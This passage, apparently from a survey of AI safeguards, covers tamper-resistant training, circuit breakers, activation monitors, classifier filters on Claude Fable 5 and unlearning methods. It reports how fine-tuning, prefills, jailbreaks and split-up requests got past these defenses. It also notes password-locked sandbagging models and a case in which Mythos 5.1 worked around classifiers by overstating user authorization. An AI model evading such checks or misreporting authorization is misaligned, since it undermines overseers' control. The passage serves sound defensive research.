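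The study also compared the retrained model with other models to decide whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what attackers already had. In biology, the retrained model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and worse on the rest, and in outside tests the two were about level. The retrained model never beat o3 at hacking. Among open-weight models, it was generally the best at biology, though often by a small margin. The other open models had not received the same hostile training, so the study underestimates how capable attackers could make them and, if anything, overstates the lead of gpt-oss.

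According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach its "High" threshold in either field. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The argument for release therefore rested on the model's limited competence rather than its refusals, which is appropriate for a model that anyone can retrain. The conclusion is still an estimate based on one laboratory's best attempt. Wallace and colleagues mention that their training dataset was fairly small, and that more pretraining, for instance on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not.

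### Training a model to resist retraining

Could a developer make the weights themselves resist? The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They began with an ordinary safeguard that disrupts how the model represents dangerous text. Then they repeated a loop. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for up to 64 steps. The developer measures how well the tampered copy handles the dangerous material, and adjusts the original weights so that the next tampered copy will do worse. The training goal is

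minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

The first term averages over simulated attacks, and the second penalizes the loss of ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between the terms. The method treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, because it is impractical to calculate exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the result of a whole fine-tuning run.

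When the researchers used an L_TR that simply maximized the attacker's error, the model learned to make the error very large in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. An L_TR that trained the tampered copy to be as uncertain as possible about each next token worked better, holding the attacker back throughout the simulated run.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The last two columns are averages over as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks, and the final column is for RMU, an earlier unlearning method.

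| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | RMU, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. A version designed to protect refusals did less well. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

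Outside tests contradicted the first version's table, which looks like strong evidence of removal. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the published biosecurity model five times each, varying only the random elements of training. The original paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy. In the repeats, the best run of each attack passed 60%, not far short of the unprotected model. Small changes to the training settings made recovery consistent.

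Training on unrelated text also largely restored the TAR model's scores on the blocked knowledge. The testers used biology texts whose content TAR was designed to retain, which should have contained none of that knowledge. With another defense, RepNoise, training on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the model's harmful answering. An early version of the TAR model rose from near chance to above 45% accuracy without any further training, when the testers put the questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but responded cautiously to harmless biology questions.

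Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked mainly by making the first steps of retraining unstable. Large early changes to the weights would then have damaged the whole model, and on a test that damage would look like missing knowledge. If so, TAR blocked retraining rather than removing the knowledge. Averaging results across attacks also made TAR look better than it was, because most of the attacks were variations on one procedure and an attacker needs only one to work.

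The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the revised version claims only hundreds. Even that much resistance may be useful. Qi and colleagues compare such safeguards to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. But resisting fine-tuning for a limited number of steps doesn't show that the ability has been removed from the model.

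### Recovery tests in 2026

Inconsistent testing had made defenses hard to compare, so Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Most of the nine retrain the model's weights, on harmful or harmless data, and one alters its internal representations while it runs. An automated search tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. The researchers then took the most harmful result among settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth.

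Without that limit, the search could turn Qwen3-8B into a model that looked very harmful on StrongREJECT while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to everything but would probably be little help with anything difficult.

Even with the limit, at least one method brought each of the 21 models to a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, including five variants of Llama 3 with published defenses. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.86 and 0.93 in a smaller trial. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model defended with it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against 45% for the undefended model. Only 8 points of that drop came from failing to follow the answer format.

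The results were better against weaker attacks. When harmful examples made up only 2% of a short training run, a carefully tuned defense called Booster kept Qwen3-8B's score at 0.07, versus 0.56 without the defense. So this kind of training may protect against careless customers, or against someone slipping a few bad examples into a large data set, but do little to stop a determined attacker.

Hossain and colleagues also found that tampered versions of Llama 3 that had been through post-training generally scored as more harmful than tampered base models, yet the two groups refused about equally often. The higher scores seem to come from better answers. Because a StrongREJECT score combines willingness to answer with the quality of the answer, these higher scores could have been mistaken for weaker resistance to tampering.

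*Gradient Immunity* (August 2026) reports much stronger results for a newer defense. The rate of successful harmful requests was the same before and after harmful fine-tuning in all six combinations of model and data set. The defense computes a ratio from the model's internal state and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to block a request. The developer sets the threshold before release so that every harmful reference example is blocked, and it stayed fixed throughout the tests. Fine-tuning therefore did not help harmful requests get past the check, but the model may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Given what happened to TAR, people who did not design the defense also need to test it.

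Such a test would also have to cover methods other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that resistance to harmful training is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, because people who run their own copies can instead manipulate prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources and leaves the weights unchanged.

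## What do circuit breakers interrupt?

Model C in the first section kept its dangerous knowledge, but some mechanism ruined its harmful answers as they formed. Circuit breakers are an attempt to train such a mechanism into a real model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version, representation rerouting, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They say it takes away a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs", which would make it a form of removal, but the training procedure is designed to do something weaker.

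### How rerouting works

The training uses two sets of text. The harmful set contains requests and answers that the researchers generated with an uncensored model. The retain set, which is meant to preserve the model's usual behavior, contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, extra examples of refusals. A model that refuses reliably would seldom enter the internal states the researchers want to change, so the harmful set also includes answers with the requests deleted.

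The researchers freeze the original model and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model processes text. Only the adapter learns. At each step, the original model and the modified one read the same text, and the training procedure compares their internal states at two layers. Let h be the original state and h′ the modified one. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_s = ReLU( cos(h, h′) ), where cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

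The cosine is 1 when the two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the training stops pushing once the states reach a right angle. On the retain set, the loss is simply the distance between the two states:

L_r = ‖h − h′‖

At step t of T, the training minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

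The constant α sets the overall strength and was 10 for Llama 3. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the rerouting loss and shifts to weighting the two losses equally by the end. It took 150 steps, about 20 minutes on one processor.

A real internal state has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the original model's state on a harmful passage is (3, 4). The modified model starts with the same state, so the cosine between the two states is 1. If training moves the modified model's state to (5, 0), the cosine falls to (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. If training moves it to (4, −3), the cosine and the rerouting loss are both 0.

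Suppose also that the state on a harmless passage has drifted from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4), a distance of 0.5. Halfway through training, c_s is 7.5 and c_r is 2.5. With the harmful state at (5, 0), the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75, and the drift accounts for about a fifth of it. At the end both weights are 5, so the same two states would give a loss of 5.5, nearly half of it from the drift. The training therefore breaks the harmful processing first and then puts more and more weight on repairing any damage to the rest.

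The state (4, −3) is (3, 4) turned through a right angle. It has the same length, and turning it back would recover the original. The loss only requires the new state to point in a different direction, where the later layers presumably can't use it as they did before. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which uses circuit breaking as a baseline, describes a stronger aim for the method, which is to scramble harmful processing until no linearly encoded information about it is left.

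### What sets off the breaker

Unlike refusal training, rerouting is triggered by activations that represent harmful content, so it can act after the model has already agreed to help. Training a model to return to refusal mid-answer also works after the answer has begun, but it teaches the model to write an apology. Rerouting disrupts the activations the model uses to produce the next words, and the answer typically becomes incoherent.

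To look for this change directly, Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 the first words of a harmful answer and compared its internal states with and without the circuit breaker. From layer 10 onward, the states began to diverge sharply while the model was still reading the supplied words. In one example with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the breaker acted only after the model had started writing.

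The request itself can also trigger the breaker. The researchers applied the rerouting loss to the user requests in the harmful set as well as to the answers, because this made the protection stronger. A low rate of harmful answers could come partly from changes in how the model processes requests. Only tests that supply the start of the answer, or otherwise get past refusal, show what happens once the model is answering.

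### The original results

The table shows how often the two models gave harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks, and how often they refused 500 harmless requests from real conversations. In the third test, the researchers changed the models' activations along a direction associated with refusal.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breaker | Mistral 7B | With circuit breaker |
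|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Prefilled opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Refusal signal altered | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Altering the refusal signal did not bring back most of the harmful answers, as it should have if the circuit breaker had only strengthened refusal. This is good evidence that the breaker is a separate mechanism. The prefill results support the same conclusion, although the researchers used generic openings that only agreed to the request, and they note that more specific ones can work better.

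Circuit breakers made Llama 3 slightly but noticeably less useful for harmless requests. It refused nearly three times as many of them as before. Its MMLU score fell only from 65.6% to 65.0%, so it kept its general knowledge, which the retain loss was designed to preserve.

Zou and colleagues also trained a circuit breaker for agents and tested it on 100 requests for harmful actions. When they forced the model to begin its response with the name of a software tool, much like a prefill, it carried out 14% of the requests with the breaker and 82% without it. The breaker also slightly raised the model's score on a test of ordinary tool use. A user had asked for each harmful action, so the result doesn't show whether a breaker would stop an agent that began sabotaging its work unasked.

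The protection depended on what the harmful set contained. When the researchers trained separate breakers on six categories of harm, each worked best on its own category, and breakers trained on a broad category such as illegal activities transferred better than those trained on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Orgad and colleagues found that the effect of pruning weights for a single category transferred considerably to others. The two methods are too different to compare directly, but a developer can't assume that a breaker trained on one kind of harm will cover another.

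Circuit breakers were less robust in later, stronger tests than in the first ones. One reason may be that, over several turns of conversation, a model comes to represent its own harmful answer as harmless, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes evidence for this.

### Methods that followed

One line of work gives the interrupted answer a better ending than gibberish. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) pushes the model's states away from unsafe ones and toward refusal. *HARC* (2026), a later method that links the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, gives the loss as

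L = ½‖v_s‖² − α‖v_u‖² − β cos(A_u) + γ KL(M ‖ M′)

Here v_s and v_u are the changes that training makes to the model's state on safe and unsafe text. The first term keeps the change on safe text small, and the second rewards a large change on unsafe text. The third moves the unsafe states, A_u, toward refusal, and the last keeps the predictions of the new model M′ close to those of the original M. Zou and colleagues' loss stops rewarding further change once the new state on unsafe text is at a right angle to the original state, whereas the second term here keeps rewarding larger changes. Neither loss measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

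Other researchers intervene while the model is running. *BarrierSteer* (2026) calculates a correction to the internal state for each token instead of training an adapter beforehand. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) train adapters with adjustable strength. They trained one on advice and stories in which an AI follows Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and another on similar documents about careful work, without ethical content. Subtracting the second from the first left mainly the effect of the principles.

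Neither set of documents contained harmful requests, but the combined adapter raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of successful defense against multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, depending on the version and the test. An operator could increase the adapter's strength when a conversation looks suspicious and reduce it otherwise. At a strength of zero, the original model answers, so the adapter blocks harmful behavior without removing the ability behind it.

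### Monitors that stop an answer midway

A developer can also monitor for harmful states instead of changing them. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the activations at every token of an answer. As soon as it flagged a token, software replaced the answer with a refusal. They set the classifier's threshold so that it stopped about as many harmless answers as rerouting did. Over five tests, the classifier cut the average rate of harmful answers from 32.6% to 6.8% in Llama 3 and from 80.6% to 14.3% in Mistral. Rerouting did somewhat better, at 3.1% and 11.2%. The attacks weren't designed to get around the classifier, so these results may overstate how well it works.

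Researchers have since worked on making such monitors practical. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that they can be cheaper than text classifiers because they reuse activations the model has already computed, and that they often detect a problem earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe, which estimates the probability of harm at token t from the activations a_t:

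p_t = σ( w · a_t + b )

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The system smooths the scores over successive tokens, because one odd token could otherwise stop a harmless answer. For instance, scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.1 average about 0.31, which is below a threshold of 0.5 even though the third score is above it.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests a monitor against prefills. The monitor reads the model's activations during the first few tokens the model writes after the supplied opening. Together with a second probe that reads the request, it reduced the success rate of prefills from 68% to 8% on a Mistral model and from 53% to 0% on a Llama model. Stopping the answer worked much better than steering the model toward refusal at the same point, because steering couldn't overcome the text already in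 place. The monitor also relied on different information in the activations from what steering changes, which fits the probe results of Zhang and colleagues.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends using activation monitors alongside filters on requests and answers, and warns that the monitors need careful calibration. These monitors are gates because they leave the model's weights unchanged. A rerouted model is harder to classify because training has changed how it processes harmful text.

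### Whether fine-tuning restores the answers

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied rerouting and seven other unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using 1,600 texts on potentially dangerous biology as the harmful set. Rerouting had the best overall score for suppressing knowledge of the subject while preserving general ability. Accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP fell from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give.

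The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge. The best of five methods that changed only the prompt raised accuracy to 28%. The best of six that changed the weights or activations raised it to 66%, recovering about nine-tenths of the accuracy the model had lost. A tester who tried only prompts could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Fine-tuning was especially effective, recovering more than 30 percentage points for every method that had kept the model useful, including rerouting. Che and colleagues say that 16 training steps were enough, although the settings they list include some runs of up to 50. Some of the training texts contained hazardous biology and might have taught the model a little. But a single step on 64 biology texts without hazardous content raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and the models could hardly have learned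 the hazardous material from those texts.

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show that a model can write a usable answer again. Hossain and colleagues scored written answers, and they could make 21 models highly harmful, including the Llama 3 model that Zou and colleagues released. They also tested a successor that adds contrastive learning, which trains a model to keep safe and harmful states apart. After malicious tampering, the successor and the undefended model both averaged 0.85 on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more harmful answers. After harmless fine-tuning, the successor scored 0.26 and the undefended model 0.35, so the defense may offer some protection against accidental damage.

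Fine-tuning does not always succeed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) first tested another technique, grafting, on password-locked models like those of Greenblatt and colleagues. Grafting sets part of the model's internal state to the value it has when the model answers properly. On 11 ordinary password-locked models, it recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

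Le and colleagues then added rerouting to a locked model, following the design of an earlier benchmark, The Elicitation Game. Grafting now failed completely, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Even a correction that closely reproduced the unlocked states didn't bring back the right answers. They explain that the rerouting acts again each time the model processes a token, so later layers undo a fixed correction made earlier, which makes rerouting harder to reverse than turning (4, −3) back into (3, 4).

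In a released model of the same kind, grafting appeared to recover 89% of the hidden performance when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favored. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

Without the password, the rerouted model looked much like one that had lost the ability. But the password brought its accuracy to within 4 percentage points of the original level, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary locked model. The model had kept the ability throughout, and the fine-tuning had failed to bring it out.

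Zou and colleagues' original tests showed that a safeguard can take effect after a model has begun its answer. None of the tests involved retraining the weights, so they could not establish that the model had lost the ability to produce harmful answers. A developer who claims to have removed that ability needs separate evidence.

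## What do input and output filters leave in the model?

A filter is separate from the model, so it leaves all of the model's abilities in place. A developer can measure what a filter blocks by switching it off, which is not possible with refusal training. Outsiders can see such a comparison in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different filters.

### How a filter decides

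Most filters rely on a classifier, usually a smaller model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. The classifier scores each text, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. An output filter often repeats the scoring as the answer streams to the user, so it can cut off an answer that starts harmlessly and then turns dangerous. Some filters score the request and the answer together, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular request.

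Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Harmful requests are rare, so most of what a filter blocks can be harmless even when the filter is accurate. Let π be the share of all requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests the filter flags, and f the share of harmless requests it flags. The chance that a flagged request is really harmful is then

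P(harmful | flagged) = tπ / ( tπ + f(1 − π) )

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful requests and blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If the developer lowers the threshold until the filter flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, it catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm those four requests could cause.

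A second classifier can improve both figures. Suppose the service uses the lower threshold only to choose which requests to send to a larger classifier, which then clears 98% of the harmless ones and blocks 97% of the harmful ones. Together the two classifiers block 96 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, and the larger one processes only about 5% of the traffic.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the requests that a developer blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless. A wide margin annoys users, but it limits the damage from small bypasses. Someone who gets just past the threshold will mostly get answers to requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to do harm.

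### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2025) reported the first large public test of such a system. The constitution is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

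Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, spent more than 3,000 hours searching a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would unlock a range of forbidden answers. They found none, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing.

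The 3,000 hours of red-teaming therefore tested a different version from the one with the low refusal rate. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, works in two stages, like the pair of classifiers in the example. The linear probe described in the previous section screens all traffic, and a larger classifier reads only the exchanges that look suspicious. The researchers reported that the system used one-fortieth of the computation needed by a classifier that reads every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of real traffic.

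### One model in two configurations

Anthropic released both configurations on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is for general use, and its new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards, and Anthropic at first gave it only to vetted organizations that defend critical software.

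Fable 5's cyber filter has the same two stages as *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Companies that build on the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal by default but can choose to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That upper bound is much higher than the 0.05% for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but a session can contain many requests, and Fable 5's classifiers deliberately covered a much wider range of topics, including most of biology and chemistry.

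The table compares Mythos 5 (safeguards off) and Opus 4.8 on four cyber tests from Anthropic's June system card. An exploit is a working attack on a software flaw.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: average steps toward an exploit, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model could at least write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
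| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Anthropic reports no separate scores for Fable 5, because its classifiers fired consistently on these tests and its performance was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. On the Firefox test, general users therefore get about a tenth of the success rate that the model can reach without the classifiers. On CyberGym, the classifiers make little difference, because Opus 4.8 performs nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

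When a filter sends flagged requests to a fallback model, it withholds only the abilities that the fallback lacks, so the choice of fallback matters as much as the classifier. Opus 5 produced full Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts. If flagged requests went to Opus 5 without further safeguards, the same classifiers would withhold much less.

UK AISI tested the underlying ability independently. An early version of Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Neither it nor any other model UK AISI had tested completed the attack on a similar network with some basic defenses.

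The filter does not always act at once. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Even so, when Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, the model made no progress on the company's cyber tests. These runs involved no attempts to evade the classifiers.

Outside the areas the classifiers cover, the two configurations behave alike. On harmful requests from 16 policy areas, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time and Mythos 5 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Both have the same refusal training, which handles most of these requests without the new filters.

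### Attempts to get past the classifiers

A failed attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that the model lacked the skill. To tell these apart, Anthropic chose attack tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. An automated red-teamer had up to 400 turns with each model and could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also had cyber safeguards, so having a filter doesn't by itself ensure that most attacks fail. Fable 5's wider margin and newer classifiers probably account for much of the difference.

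Human testers also had little success. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak and completed only two tasks, both among the simpler ones. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, all unsuccessful. But participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker might be able to do both.

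UK AISI's red-teamers got further, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. UK AISI described these results as interim and was still testing when Fable 5 came out. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. Together, these results suggest that the classifiers block familiar techniques well but are less effective against new ones written specifically for them.

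Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. It expected them to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. This assessment is about the time and effort needed to break the safeguards, and it doesn't depend on the model lacking the abilities they block.

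### Revisions after release

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with this classifier, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

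Anthropic then published details of what the cyber classifiers should block. This includes prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk professional work, such as authorized attempts to break into a client's network. The classifiers also block a large share of low-risk security work as part of the safety margin, but they should allow plainly defensive tasks, such as fixing known flaws.

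The same document proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have gets the lowest rating, however broadly it works. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw, would have been severe before the flaw became public in December 2021, but would get the lowest rating today. The scale therefore measures how far a model exceeds what attackers can get elsewhere, and a filter can become less necessary as other tools improve.

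Anthropic also changed Fable 5's biology filter, which blocked almost all biology requests at launch. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Opus 5.

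Anthropic released version 5.1 on September 1, again as one model in two configurations. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to have far fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5.

The gap between what the weights could do and what the public could use had widened in the meantime. Mythos 5.1 produced full Firefox exploits in 98.0% of attempts, and its ExploitBench average rose to 12.61. But on most interfaces, cyber requests flagged in Fable 5.1 still went to Opus 4.8, so general users got roughly the same help with these tasks as in June.

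Version 5.2, released on November 9, keeps the two configurations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through expanded verification programs.

### Advantages and weaknesses of leaving the ability in place

With filters, a developer can use a single set of weights to give an ability to one customer and withhold it from another. If Anthropic had managed to remove the model's skill at writing exploits, it would have needed a second model for the companies that use that skill to find and repair flaws. A filter is also fairly easy to inspect. Its rules are written down, and testers don't need to work out what the main model knows to measure how often the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

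Some evidence suggests that a good filter is harder to get past than refusal training. The automated red-teamer completed most of its tasks with Opus 4.6, which had no cyber safeguards that block requests, and only 5% with Fable 5. These models differ in other ways, so a fairer comparison would run the same red-teamer against Mythos 5. An output filter may also catch attacks that refusal training misses. If someone supplies the opening of an answer, refusal training may fail, but the filter still checks the harmful text that follows. Using both safeguards gives the most protection when they fail on different requests.

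A filter is less effective when no single exchange looks harmful. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one involved only permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into individually acceptable requests without giving Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, and in each of those a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

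Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone, though this has not been measured. If they can, these breaks gave the testers little. The company also keeps records of all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

The model itself can also get around its filter. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Still, tests in which only the user tries to evade the filter would not reveal this problem.

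False alarms also make the model less useful for ordinary work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards being triggered by tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

Filters protect only where the developer runs the model. In June, Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for every user and then bring it back with a stricter classifier. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss, because people can download the weights and run the model themselves. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have the model without its filters.

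## Does unlearning erase knowledge or hide it?

Unlike a filter, unlearning changes the weights, so if it fully worked, every copy of the model would be safe, including stolen copies and copies that people retrain. But in most tests so far, a modest amount of further training has brought back much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove.

### How developers train a model to forget

Unlearning uses two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on hazardous biology. The retain set contains material on which the model should perform as well as before. Training a new model without the forget set usually costs too much, so developers fine-tune the existing model to approximate the result.

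The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training reduces the model's error on its examples, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

L_GA(θ) = E_forget[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Training makes this loss as small as possible. A logarithm has no lower limit, so nothing tells the procedure to stop once the model no longer produces the answer, and each step can change the model as much as the last. General performance soon drops to zero and the model writes gibberish, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

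Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push weaken as it succeeds. It adapts direct preference optimization by treating the forget set as rejected answers with no preferred ones. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E_forget[ log(1 + r^β) ]

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1, so both methods take the same first step. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundred times less likely, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark made of biographies of 200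 fictitious authors. It was the first method to give reasonable results when the forget set covered half of the data or more, while earlier methods had trouble with a tenth.

The third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), ignores the model's answers and works on its activations at a chosen layer. Let h(x) be the activations of the model in training, h₀(x) those of the original model, u a random vector and c a number that sets its length. The loss is

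L_RMU(θ) = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The first term pulls the activations on forget-set text toward a point unrelated to the text, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term penalizes any change in the activations on retained text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The rerouting loss used for circuit breakers is similar, but it only requires the new activations to be at a right angle to the old ones, while RMU pulls them toward a particular point.

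### A test of hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test that most of these studies use. The test is public and is meant to measure dangerous knowledge without revealing it. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-option questions about biological, chemical and computer security, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, a component of it or closely related to it. The version in the ICML proceedings has 3,668 questions.

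Li and colleagues checked whether these questions were a fair substitute by testing two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to release. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. A low score on the public questions therefore suggests that a model also lacks the dangerous knowledge. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a workable plan.

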